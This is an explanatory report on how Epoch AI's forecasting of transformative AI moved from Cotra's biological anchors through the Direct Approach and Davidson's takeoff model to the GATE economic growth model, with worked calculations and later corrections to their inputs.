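# Epoch AI's path from biological anchors to models of economic automation, 2022–2025

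## What did Epoch set out to forecast, and what did it make of the biological anchors report?

Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on trends in machine learning and builds quantitative models of how AI might develop. Seven people founded it in 2022: Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Marius Hobbhahn, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos. They said they aimed to clarify when and how people would develop transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to gather trend data and to build forecasting models that would take their parameters from it. They had already compiled figures for the computation used to train more than a hundred machine learning models.

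Both lines of work measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a training run is the amount of computation used to create a model. These totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM, for instance, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters also use "effective compute", in which doubling algorithmic efficiency counts as doubling computation.

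When Epoch started, the best-known attempt to turn these quantities into a date was a draft report of more than 200 pages by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She posted it to the forum LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

### Cotra's method

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked in which year a developer could first afford the computation needed to train a single transformative model, which is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. The answer depends on how much computation the training run would need with the algorithms of 2020 and how much a developer could buy in each later year.

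The first estimate, the compute requirement, had no obvious source, because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. Several answers are defensible, and they differ by many orders of magnitude. She chose six of them, the biological anchors, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it assumes about the training run | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
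|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
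| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | none | 10% |

(Ho's later review swaps the weights for the short and long horizons. The table follows Cotra's own text.)

The evolution and lifetime anchors count operations directly. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. She raised the figure for the lifetime anchor, partly because things engineers build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

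The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight and need more steps. Cotra began with the brain's processing speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on her central estimate, and allowed a transformative model ten times as much. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and from that ratio she got about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. A scaling law, here a formula fitted to earlier training results, then gave the amount of data that a model of that size needs. The pieces multiply:

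training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants from the scaling law, with α at about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. That might be a single word for writing passable English, or several months for learning a skill that takes that long to learn. Since H is a multiplier, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much computation.

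Cotra then trimmed the low end of every distribution. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP without having a transformative effect, so she gave no probability to requirements below that level and reduced the probability of those between it and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have made a great deal of money from it. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

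The second estimate, of affordability, rests on three projections. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation required about every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

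For each year from 2025 to 2100, the model calculates the probability of transformative AI by that year as the share of the distribution of computation requirements that a developer could afford to meet. The probability is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The 10% that she set aside for "none of these" counts as no transformative AI this century, so the probability by 2100 cannot exceed 90% however cheap computation becomes.

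Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard. The model treats computation as the only real obstacle and assumes brute-force training on the hardest tasks, and he thought both assumptions were almost certainly wrong in detail. He still found the model useful for setting bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run one could imagine needing, so Karnofsky found a probability below 25% by that year hard to defend. He found a probability above 50% by 2036 about as hard to defend.

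### Ho's review

Anson Ho's review, which Epoch AI published in May 2022, mostly explains the biological anchors report. Ho thought the report had already influenced many AI safety researchers but that few people had read it in full, so he presented its argument as a set of linked diagrams. He called the report one of the first serious attempts at a concrete framework for forecasting transformative AI.

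He had two main kinds of doubt. The first concerned the effective horizon length, which nobody can measure or extrapolate and which ranges over nine orders of magnitude across the neural network anchors. Cotra agreed, and called it "currently my biggest source of uncertainty". The median compute requirement ranges from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP depending on the horizon, and Cotra weighted the three horizons by her own judgment of how plausible each one is. A year later, Epoch tried to estimate the requirement without relying on comparisons to the brain, using a method it called the Direct Approach.

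Second, Ho was unsure that current trends would hold for more than several years, while the projections run for 75. He gave the example of OpenAI's influential 2018 estimate of how fast the computation in the largest training runs was growing. Epoch had found from its own data that the estimate was too aggressive, with signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Ho also asked whether computation would still be the main bottleneck in a decade, and how far to trust a model that leaves out new paradigms such as optical computing.

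Growth in this example was slower than forecast, which would push Cotra's dates back, but correcting her largest error would bring them forward.

### The weights of January 2023

In January 2023, Epoch AI compared the report with other forecasts in a literature review of AI timelines. The review covered ten forecasts. Five were model-based, meaning they came from explicit calculations, and five were judgment-based, meaning they were the stated beliefs of individuals or groups. These groups included Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, and users of the forecasting platform Metaculus.

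Eight Epoch staff members weighted the models and the forecasters separately. They judged how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster, whether a person or a group, was to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch scaled each staff member's weights to add up to one, then averaged them across the eight.

Biological anchors got the highest average weight of the models, 0.50. "Semi-informative priors", a model by Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher who also advised Epoch, came second with 0.28. It treats the history of AI research, usually from 1956, as a run of failed trials, and makes no comparison with the brain. It uses a generalised form of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for judging the odds of success from past attempts, to estimate the chance that the next trial succeeds. A trial can be a calendar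 year or a given amount of research effort. The model gives only a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100. A third model, based on past shifts in the growth rate of the world economy, got 0.16, and two others got 0.03 each.

The individual weights behind these averages varied widely, from 0.14 to 0.83 for biological anchors. The person at 0.14 gave Davidson's priors 0.43, while the person at 0.83 gave them 0.08. Epoch attributed the disagreement to different preferences between "inside-view" models, which use detailed data about computation and algorithms, and "outside-view" models, which rely on broad historical base rates. Some staff weighted the two kinds equally and others favoured the inside view.

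With these weights, the average of the five models gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089, while the judgment-based forecasts gave 57% and 2045. Those forecasts included Cotra's own, whose median she had moved to 2040 in August 2022.

Much of the 44-year gap between the models and the judgments comes from the averaging. Nearly half the models' weight went to outside-view ones whose medians lie beyond 2100, and these push the combined median far past 2052. Biological anchors alone account for more than four fifths of the 27%. Epoch also combined the two groups by different formulas, a plain average of probabilities for the models and a geometric mean of odds for the judgments, and warned that the results depend on the formula even more than on the weights.

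The weights showed how much Epoch's staff trusted each model relative to the others on the list, so neither median was Epoch's own forecast. Epoch stated that the weights did not necessarily reflect anyone's all-things-considered timelines, and that the team did not necessarily endorse the conclusions of the models it rated highest. Someone could give biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and still expect transformative AI long before or long after 2052.

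### The inputs against events

Several people have checked the inputs to Cotra's model, which are easier to test than the date it forecasts. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used predictions of some of the same quantities from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Combining their numbers with Cotra's compute requirement moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090. Some of the superforecasters' predictions soon proved wrong. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by Epoch's estimate developers had already passed that in 2023. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was at that point still more than ten times Epoch's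 estimate.

Hadshar's comparison also suggested that algorithms were improving much faster than Cotra had assumed. Cotra had assumed that the computation needed for a given result halved every 2 to 3.5 years, but in December 2022 Epoch estimated from historical data that it halved every 0.75 years. The literature review came out a month later and still gave Cotra's original dates.

That input proved to be the furthest off. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who had put Epoch's newer data into Davidson's takeoff model, a 2023 successor to Cotra's. Alexander found that Cotra had been fairly close on spending and on the price of computation, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. She had assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, and the measured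 rate was about 200%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the same rate, reporting that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. Over a decade, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 14 and 200% a year to a factor of about 59,000, a difference of more than three and a half orders of magnitude.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by nearly 70% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggested the opposite, that progress is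 slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the easy improvements, and faster at the frontier. Cotra had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and she expected many readers to change the assumption.

Alexander says overall effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, against an expected 3.6. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical computation alone. Crox compared growth of about 12 times a year with the 2.5 times assumed in Davidson's model.

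Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, and he cites Crox's rerun of the takeoff model, which gives a date around 2030. Crox's breakdown supports only part of this. The faster growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift, about half, came from a more debatable change to the compute requirement, an input that had worried both Ho and Cotra. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and so cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

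Alexander thinks the anchors mattered little, because the result barely changes if you keep only the one for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. This shows that the average is stable when the extremes are removed, but not that it is right. Epoch kept using Cotra's estimate, and took the central compute requirement of GATE, its 2025 growth model, from her report.

Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, had seen much of the problem early. With two more years of data than Cotra, he argued that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model understated uncertainty because it used single values for the halving times of prices and algorithms instead of distributions that change over time.

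## How did the Direct Approach and the takeoff speeds model work?

In 2023 Epoch worked on two forecasting models. Its own, the Direct Approach, estimated the compute requirement from the measured performance of language models instead of from the brain. Tom Davidson designed the other, the takeoff speeds model, and Epoch wrote the code. Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement and asked how quickly automation would spread once AI could do a sizeable share of human work.

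### A judge who cannot tell the difference

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, built the Direct Approach on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert with good tools and plenty of time cannot tell a language model's scientific papers from those written by scientists, the model must be at least about as good as the scientists, because any flaw in its reasoning would help the expert tell them apart. The reverse does not hold, since a Go program can beat every human and still play in a way that nobody would mistake for a human's.

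The Direct Approach defines a model's "k-performance" as the average amount of output a judge needs to see before reliably telling it from an expert's. If a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster, because most games end sooner.

For text, the unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token on average. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models and fitted a scaling law to their losses, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they then trained to match their findings:

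L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and in theory it is the unpredictability of the text itself. Epoch AI gives A as 306 and B as 411 on the page for its interactive version of the model. (Hoffmann's team published 406.4 for A, which would slightly more than double the requirement in the example below.)

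The two remaining terms add up to the excess loss. In information theory, this is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about whether a text is real or imitated. The judge starts at even odds, adds up the evidence token by token and stops at a chosen level of confidence. When the excess loss is smaller, the judge needs more tokens to reach that level.

Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that people need more tokens than an ideal judge by a constant multiple called the slowdown factor. Nobody had measured this factor, and the two proposed an experiment to do so, in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Epoch instead took its default values from a poll of its staff.

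### A worked example

The same poll gave an 80% confidence range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length over which a model must fool a human judge. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, nearly the length of four average scientific papers. The median slowdown was 53, so an ideal judge would need about 396 tokens (21,000 / 53).

At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. A judge who stops there is right nine times in ten and wrong once, so the evidence at the stopping point averages (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or about 1.76. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the largest excess loss the model can have:

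0.8 × ln 9 / 396 ≈ 0.0044 per token

According to the scaling law, the model that reaches this loss with the least compute has about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ parameters and trains on 4.7 × 10¹⁸ tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP in total. If you ignore the judge's mistakes and drop the factor of 0.8, the excess loss is 0.0055 and the requirement is about 10³⁴ FLOP.

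Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the model in this example would need more than three million times as much text. The formula sets no limit on the amount of text available.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as an upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate science that takes less compute than imitating scientists almost perfectly. The bound is soft because it depends on the scaling law holding. Epoch thought the true requirement was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude lower, so it moved each requirement two sevenths of the way, on a log scale, toward 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time. The size of this adjustment is a judgment call. In the example, it lowers the requirement from about 10^34.7 to 10^31.9 FLOP, a factor of about 600. Epoch also trimmed the low end of the distribution, as Cotra had.

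The poll affects the result even more because the exponents in the scaling law are small, so fooling a judge for ten times as many tokens takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more computation. If the two polled quantities are independent, their uncertainty alone spreads the middle 80% of the requirements over about 18 orders of magnitude before any adjustment. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, so basing the estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain did not narrow the range much. They argued that experiments could narrow their own range, for instance by checking whether the method gives the right requirements for games that AI has already mastered.

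### How the forecast moved

To get a date, Epoch compared the requirement with projections like Cotra's, but used ranges for the growth rates instead of single values. Spending on the largest training run started at $61 million in 2023 and could rise to between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

The output changed considerably, although the method stayed the same. Hadshar recorded the 2023 results, and Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, published a later set in May 2024. Epoch had switched off the interactive version two months earlier, so the later figures presumably come from a run before the shutdown.

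| Results | Median year | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar, 2023 | 2036 | not given | 70% | 80% |
| Convergence Analysis, published May 2024 | 2033 | 42% | 71% | 79% |
| Epoch's page, later version | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |

Epoch's change log lists revisions but not how each one affected the result. The most likely cause of the earlier date is the October 2023 revision, because it replaced the growth rates that Hadshar lists beside the 2036 median. Epoch had assumed that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend for the very largest training runs, and switched to the trend for all significant runs. The page now gives 146% to 246%, which seems inconsistent with its historical range of 26% to 151% unless the new figures are ratios to the previous year's spending, which would mean growth of 46% to 146%. On either reading, spending grows faster than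 Epoch had assumed before. Epoch also raised its assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 0.21–0.65 orders of magnitude a year to 0.24–0.78.

Other revisions may have moved the date too. In July 2023 Epoch changed the model to account more explicitly for the requirement being an upper bound, which would have made the date earlier. A month later it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations, which would have made the date later. In January 2024 it stopped scaling the probabilities in its charts as though transformative AI were certain to arrive this century, which cannot explain an earlier median.

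None of these dates was Epoch's own forecast. The page warns that the outputs "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views". Epoch did endorse a much looser claim, that if trends in computation and algorithms continued, they would probably lead within several decades to AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth.

Hadshar also ran the 2023 version with inputs from the forecasting tournament of 2022. The median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, and to 2052 with those of the other experts. Slower growth in spending made the most difference. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Part of the gap may come from doubts that a sufficiently capable system would transform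 the economy so quickly. The survey defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year, while the model only covers whether someone could train such a system.

### Objections and a faulty scaling law

The forecaster Nuño Sempere called the method elegant. In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), he described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and thought the report should have made that clearer. The slowdown factor irritated him, because people could notice that they were updating too slowly and correct for it. He suspected that they also took some evidence to point to the wrong author. He also pointed out that a model might be nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally make a revealing mistake, like the badly drawn hands in AI art, in which case the judge's confidence would jump instead of rising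 gradually to the threshold.

Convergence Analysis tested how much the median forecast depends on assumptions about the judge. When it assumed that people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, the median moved from 2033 to 2076. Requiring the model to fool the judge for ten times as long moved the median to 2057.

A deeper objection is that E estimates only where one type of model, trained in one way on one collection of internet text, would stop improving. Another architecture might get lower, and scientific papers may have a different floor, so coming close to E need not mean reaching human level. In its defence, the method depends only on whether people can tell long passages by the model from real text, not on how well people predict text, which language models already do better. But the arithmetic still requires E to match the text's true unpredictability very closely.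 The example allows an excess loss of 0.0044, and Epoch's 2024 re-estimate changed E by 0.12. If the text is even 0.005 per token more predictable than E implies, no model on this curve could pass the test, however large.

That re-estimate came from an attempt to replicate Hoffmann's results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and found that the published values did not match the data. Those values implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team had used 20, which their other two methods supported. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably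 done fewer than 500.

One cause was that the paper had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. The corrected exponent is 0.366, so extra data reduces the loss considerably faster than the paper had estimated.

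Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that Epoch's own upper bound had relied on the faulty values. With the corrected values, the worked example needs about 3 × 10³² FLOP before rescaling, about two orders of magnitude less than before. When Convergence Analysis reran Epoch's code notebook for the Direct Approach, the median requirement also fell by two orders of magnitude, from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The notebook's assumptions differ from those of the interactive model, so the ten-year shift is more informative than either date.

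*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data holds up well. This supports the Direct Approach only a little, because developers can follow that advice without knowing the exact loss of a far larger model, while the worked example extends the loss curve about eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla.

### Davidson's takeoff model

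Both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach treat the arrival of transformative AI as a single threshold, and neither lets weaker AI speed up progress towards it. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, circulated as a draft in early 2023, covers the period before that threshold. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone doing those tasks. AI at the 20% starting point would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

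Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations, wrote the mathematical description and built a website where people can try their own inputs, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson chose the assumptions and drew the conclusions. He credited Carl Shulman, another researcher, with many of the core ideas, and thanked several Epoch staff for suggestions and feedback.

He started from the compute required for full automation, with a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He took Cotra's distribution and raised it by one order of magnitude because automating every cognitive task is more demanding than transformative AI. He then estimated the FLOP gap, meaning how much more effective training compute it takes to automate all tasks than to automate 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, so AI would reach 20% at 10³² FLOP and automate the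 remaining tasks as training runs grew to 10³⁶.

Davidson admitted that the evidence for the size of the gap is thin, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the gap. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. If the last tasks need training with feedback over months and the easier ones do not, the gap would be more than five.

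At each small time step, the simulation multiplies the quality of software, the computation a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The result determines which tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms, which makes the economy larger and the research faster. More money, cheaper computation and better algorithms make the next training run bigger, so AI can automate more tasks. Once AI can do a few per cent of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential and increase their investment faster.

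The feedback can be strong. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output at least doubles, provided that AI keeps up. If many more AIs than people are at work, output might rise as much as eightfold in Davidson's simplified example, but the tasks that only people can do prevent any further rise. In the full model, machines and equipment also limit output. Davidson's "wild guess" was that if nobody built more machines and equipment, unlimited AI doing every cognitive task would raise GDP only about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. AI would therefore accelerate its own development far more than the economy.

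A rough calculation that assumed a gap of four orders of magnitude and no automation by AI gave a takeoff of about eight years. Modeling human investment more fully lengthened it to 12 years, and adding automation cut it to five. Davidson and Epoch then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. The median is below five partly because low requirements rule out a wide gap, and partly because some simulations assume that research is easier to automate than other work.

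The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 Davidson gave for biological anchors. He attributed the difference mainly to feedback from automation and higher spending on training. Lowering the median compute requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP moved the date to late 2033 and shortened takeoff to 1.7 years. The lower requirement is close to the rescaled figure in the worked example, although the Direct Approach measures compute in terms of 2023 algorithms.

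If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because AI becomes useful at a lower level of computation and has longer to speed up research. Davidson thought that delaying full automation past 2060 would probably take both a very high requirement and a narrow gap.

Davidson's own median estimate for takeoff was three years, the same as in the simulations, but his 80% range was different, at 0.3 to 20 years. He gave more weight to a sudden jump in capabilities, which the model rules out, and to delays that it leaves out, such as the time needed to deploy AI and move people into other work. The model does not treat training data as a separate input, so a data shortage cannot slow progress in the model. It also does not explain why anyone would invest. Davidson set the growth of spending before and after the "wake up"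 by hand, based on precedents such as wartime munitions production and American defence research after the Second World War, and called these assumptions "hacky".

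## How does the GATE model turn computing power into economic growth?

Davidson's takeoff model is mainly about how fast AI would improve. A few months later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked what such AI would do to the economy and whether it could cause explosive growth. In this debate, explosive growth means that world output grows by more than 30% a year, compared with about 3% recently.

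The main argument is that if AI can do people's jobs, an economy can use its savings to buy labour, in the form of chips and the software that runs on them. Without such AI, it can build more machines but cannot buy more people, and extra machines add little when there is nobody to use them. Doubling both labour and machines roughly doubles output even if technology stands still. A larger workforce also makes more discoveries, so output more than doubles, and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

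Davidson had applied this theory to history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, so growth accelerated. In the late 19th century, extra output stopped leading to larger populations, and growth in the richest economies settled at a steady rate. AI workers could restore the link between output and population, because extra output could be spent on adding more of them.

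Erdil and Besiroglu gave two further reasons to expect fast growth. The AI workforce might expand quickly enough even without new discoveries, and automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a large jump in output. They also examined nine counterarguments, including that regulation might keep AI out of many jobs, other inputs to production might run short, developers might fail to make AI systems do what people want, and automation might be slow. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

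### The three modules

In March 2025 Epoch released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which turns this argument into a simulation. Erdil started the project and built the first prototype. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into computation, automation and production modules. An imaginary planner makes all the spending decisions, aiming to give an average household the most satisfying stream of consumption over time. The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

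In the first module, the planner buys effective compute by spending on more chips, research on better chips or research on better algorithms. Better algorithms improve the output of every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only with new purchases. Research has diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling the research budget makes efficiency improve only about 10% faster, and progress slows further as efficiency approaches a ceiling. The default ceiling for algorithms is 10,000 times their efficiency in early 2025.

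Under the model's cost formula, doubling the world's stock of chips within a year costs ten times as much as the same chips would without the rush. About 30% of the stock wears out each year.

In GATE, algorithmic efficiency initially doubles every 16 months, half as fast as Epoch AI estimates for language models. Epoch AI chose the slower rate because narrow benchmarks may exaggerate progress. Cotra had chosen her rate for the same reason, but it had proved far too low.

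The second module translates effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log S) / (log R − log S)

C is the effective training compute of the largest model, adjusted for extra computation when the model runs. S is the level of C at which automation starts to rise, and R is the level needed to automate every task. Below S, the share of tasks automated stays at 10%, representing work that computers already do. Between S and R, each tenfold increase in C automates the same additional share of tasks.

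The default for R is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, which Epoch took from Cotra's biological anchors as a "rough central estimate". It is half an order of magnitude above the figure in Davidson's model, which he had already raised from Cotra's. Her estimates are also for 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, and Epoch mentions no adjustment for this difference when explaining the default. Both choices make automation harder to reach. Users can set R anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, so the uncertainty is much larger than the effect of either choice.

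S depends on the FLOP gap, a concept Epoch took from Davidson. In GATE, the default gap is 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run of early 2025 and R. Epoch admits the evidence for this number is weak. It says the settings that matter most include R, the gap, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms.

In the third module, people and "digital workers" produce the world's output together with machines and buildings. A digital worker is enough inference compute to do one person's work on a task. Output depends on labour and capital as follows, leaving out a constant:

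output = labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

labour = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Here x is the number of workers on a task, human or digital. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When ρ is negative, tasks substitute poorly for each other, and the scarcest ones hold back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The planner then divides output between consumption, investment in ordinary capital and investment in AI, so the next year begins with more capital and AI.

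### Putting numbers in

The arithmetic in this example is not Epoch's. It puts the default values into GATE's formulas.

The largest training run at the start is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁵·⁷, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. The gap parameter is 55% of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, so automation starts to rise 5.9 orders of magnitude below the requirement, near 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP.

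Running a model for longer can partly replace training. In GATE, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit of 2.5 orders of magnitude. At that limit, a model trained with 10³¹ effective FLOP counts as 10³³·⁵, about halfway between 10³⁰·⁶ and 10³⁶·⁵, and can do about 55% of tasks. (The *GATE* paper also prints the gap as 0.52, which gives about 52%.) Because inference can add this much, automation begins to rise once training reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP and is complete at 10³⁴.

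A task that AI can do may still take a lot of computation. At the 55% mark, a task that needs the full inference allowance takes 100,000 times as much computation to run as it would after a big enough training run. The computation available for running AI at the start of the simulation would supply only about 1,200 digital workers for such a task. After enough further training, the same amount of computation would supply more than 120 million.

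Suppose AI labour is unlimited on 30% of tasks and absent from the rest, while capital stays fixed. When x is very large, x^ρ is almost zero, so only the other 70% of tasks count towards the average. Output rises to 1.4 times its level without AI if nobody changes jobs, and to 1.8 times if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. At 90% automation, these multiples are 10 and 45.

Thirty per cent automation therefore cannot double output until capital grows as well. It produces very fast growth only if it happens quickly, since a rise to 1.8 times over three years is about 22% a year. GATE's growth rates depend heavily on how soon the planner can increase automation, and so on how much the planner spends.

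### What the simulations gave

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025) sets out the main results. Andrei Potlogea is an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho had reviewed Cotra's report for Epoch three years earlier.

| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Defaults | The best level of AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, 24% of world output |
| Defaults | World output grows 23% in 2027 |
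| Defaults | Growth can pass 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% at roughly 50–70% |
| Undervalued research and uncertain investors | AI investment in 2025 falls to about 15% of world output |
| Both of these, and workers who cannot change tasks | Growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and passes 30% around full automation |

The last two rows use optional add-ons, which Epoch built because the default results looked too aggressive. The first add-on reduces the apparent value of research tenfold, since companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. In the second, investors initially see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The third restricts every worker to one task.

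Potlogea and Ho expected the add-ons to slow growth more than they did. But the second add-on only makes investors hesitate. Full automation still turns out to be possible in the simulation, so the result does not show what would happen if automation stalled at 30%.

Investment in the model is so large because the planner foresees the gains from automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of that work, so it is worth paying a great deal to reach full automation sooner. Potlogea and Ho took this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. In their post, they compared the $25 trillion with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. They could not fully explain why actual spending was so much lower, but suggested that investors might know of obstacles missing from the model.

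The growth figure for 2027 depended on the world spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, and actual spending was far lower. Potlogea and Ho called the growth figure "extremely unlikely" to prove correct. Epoch AI also says that GATE's outputs are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

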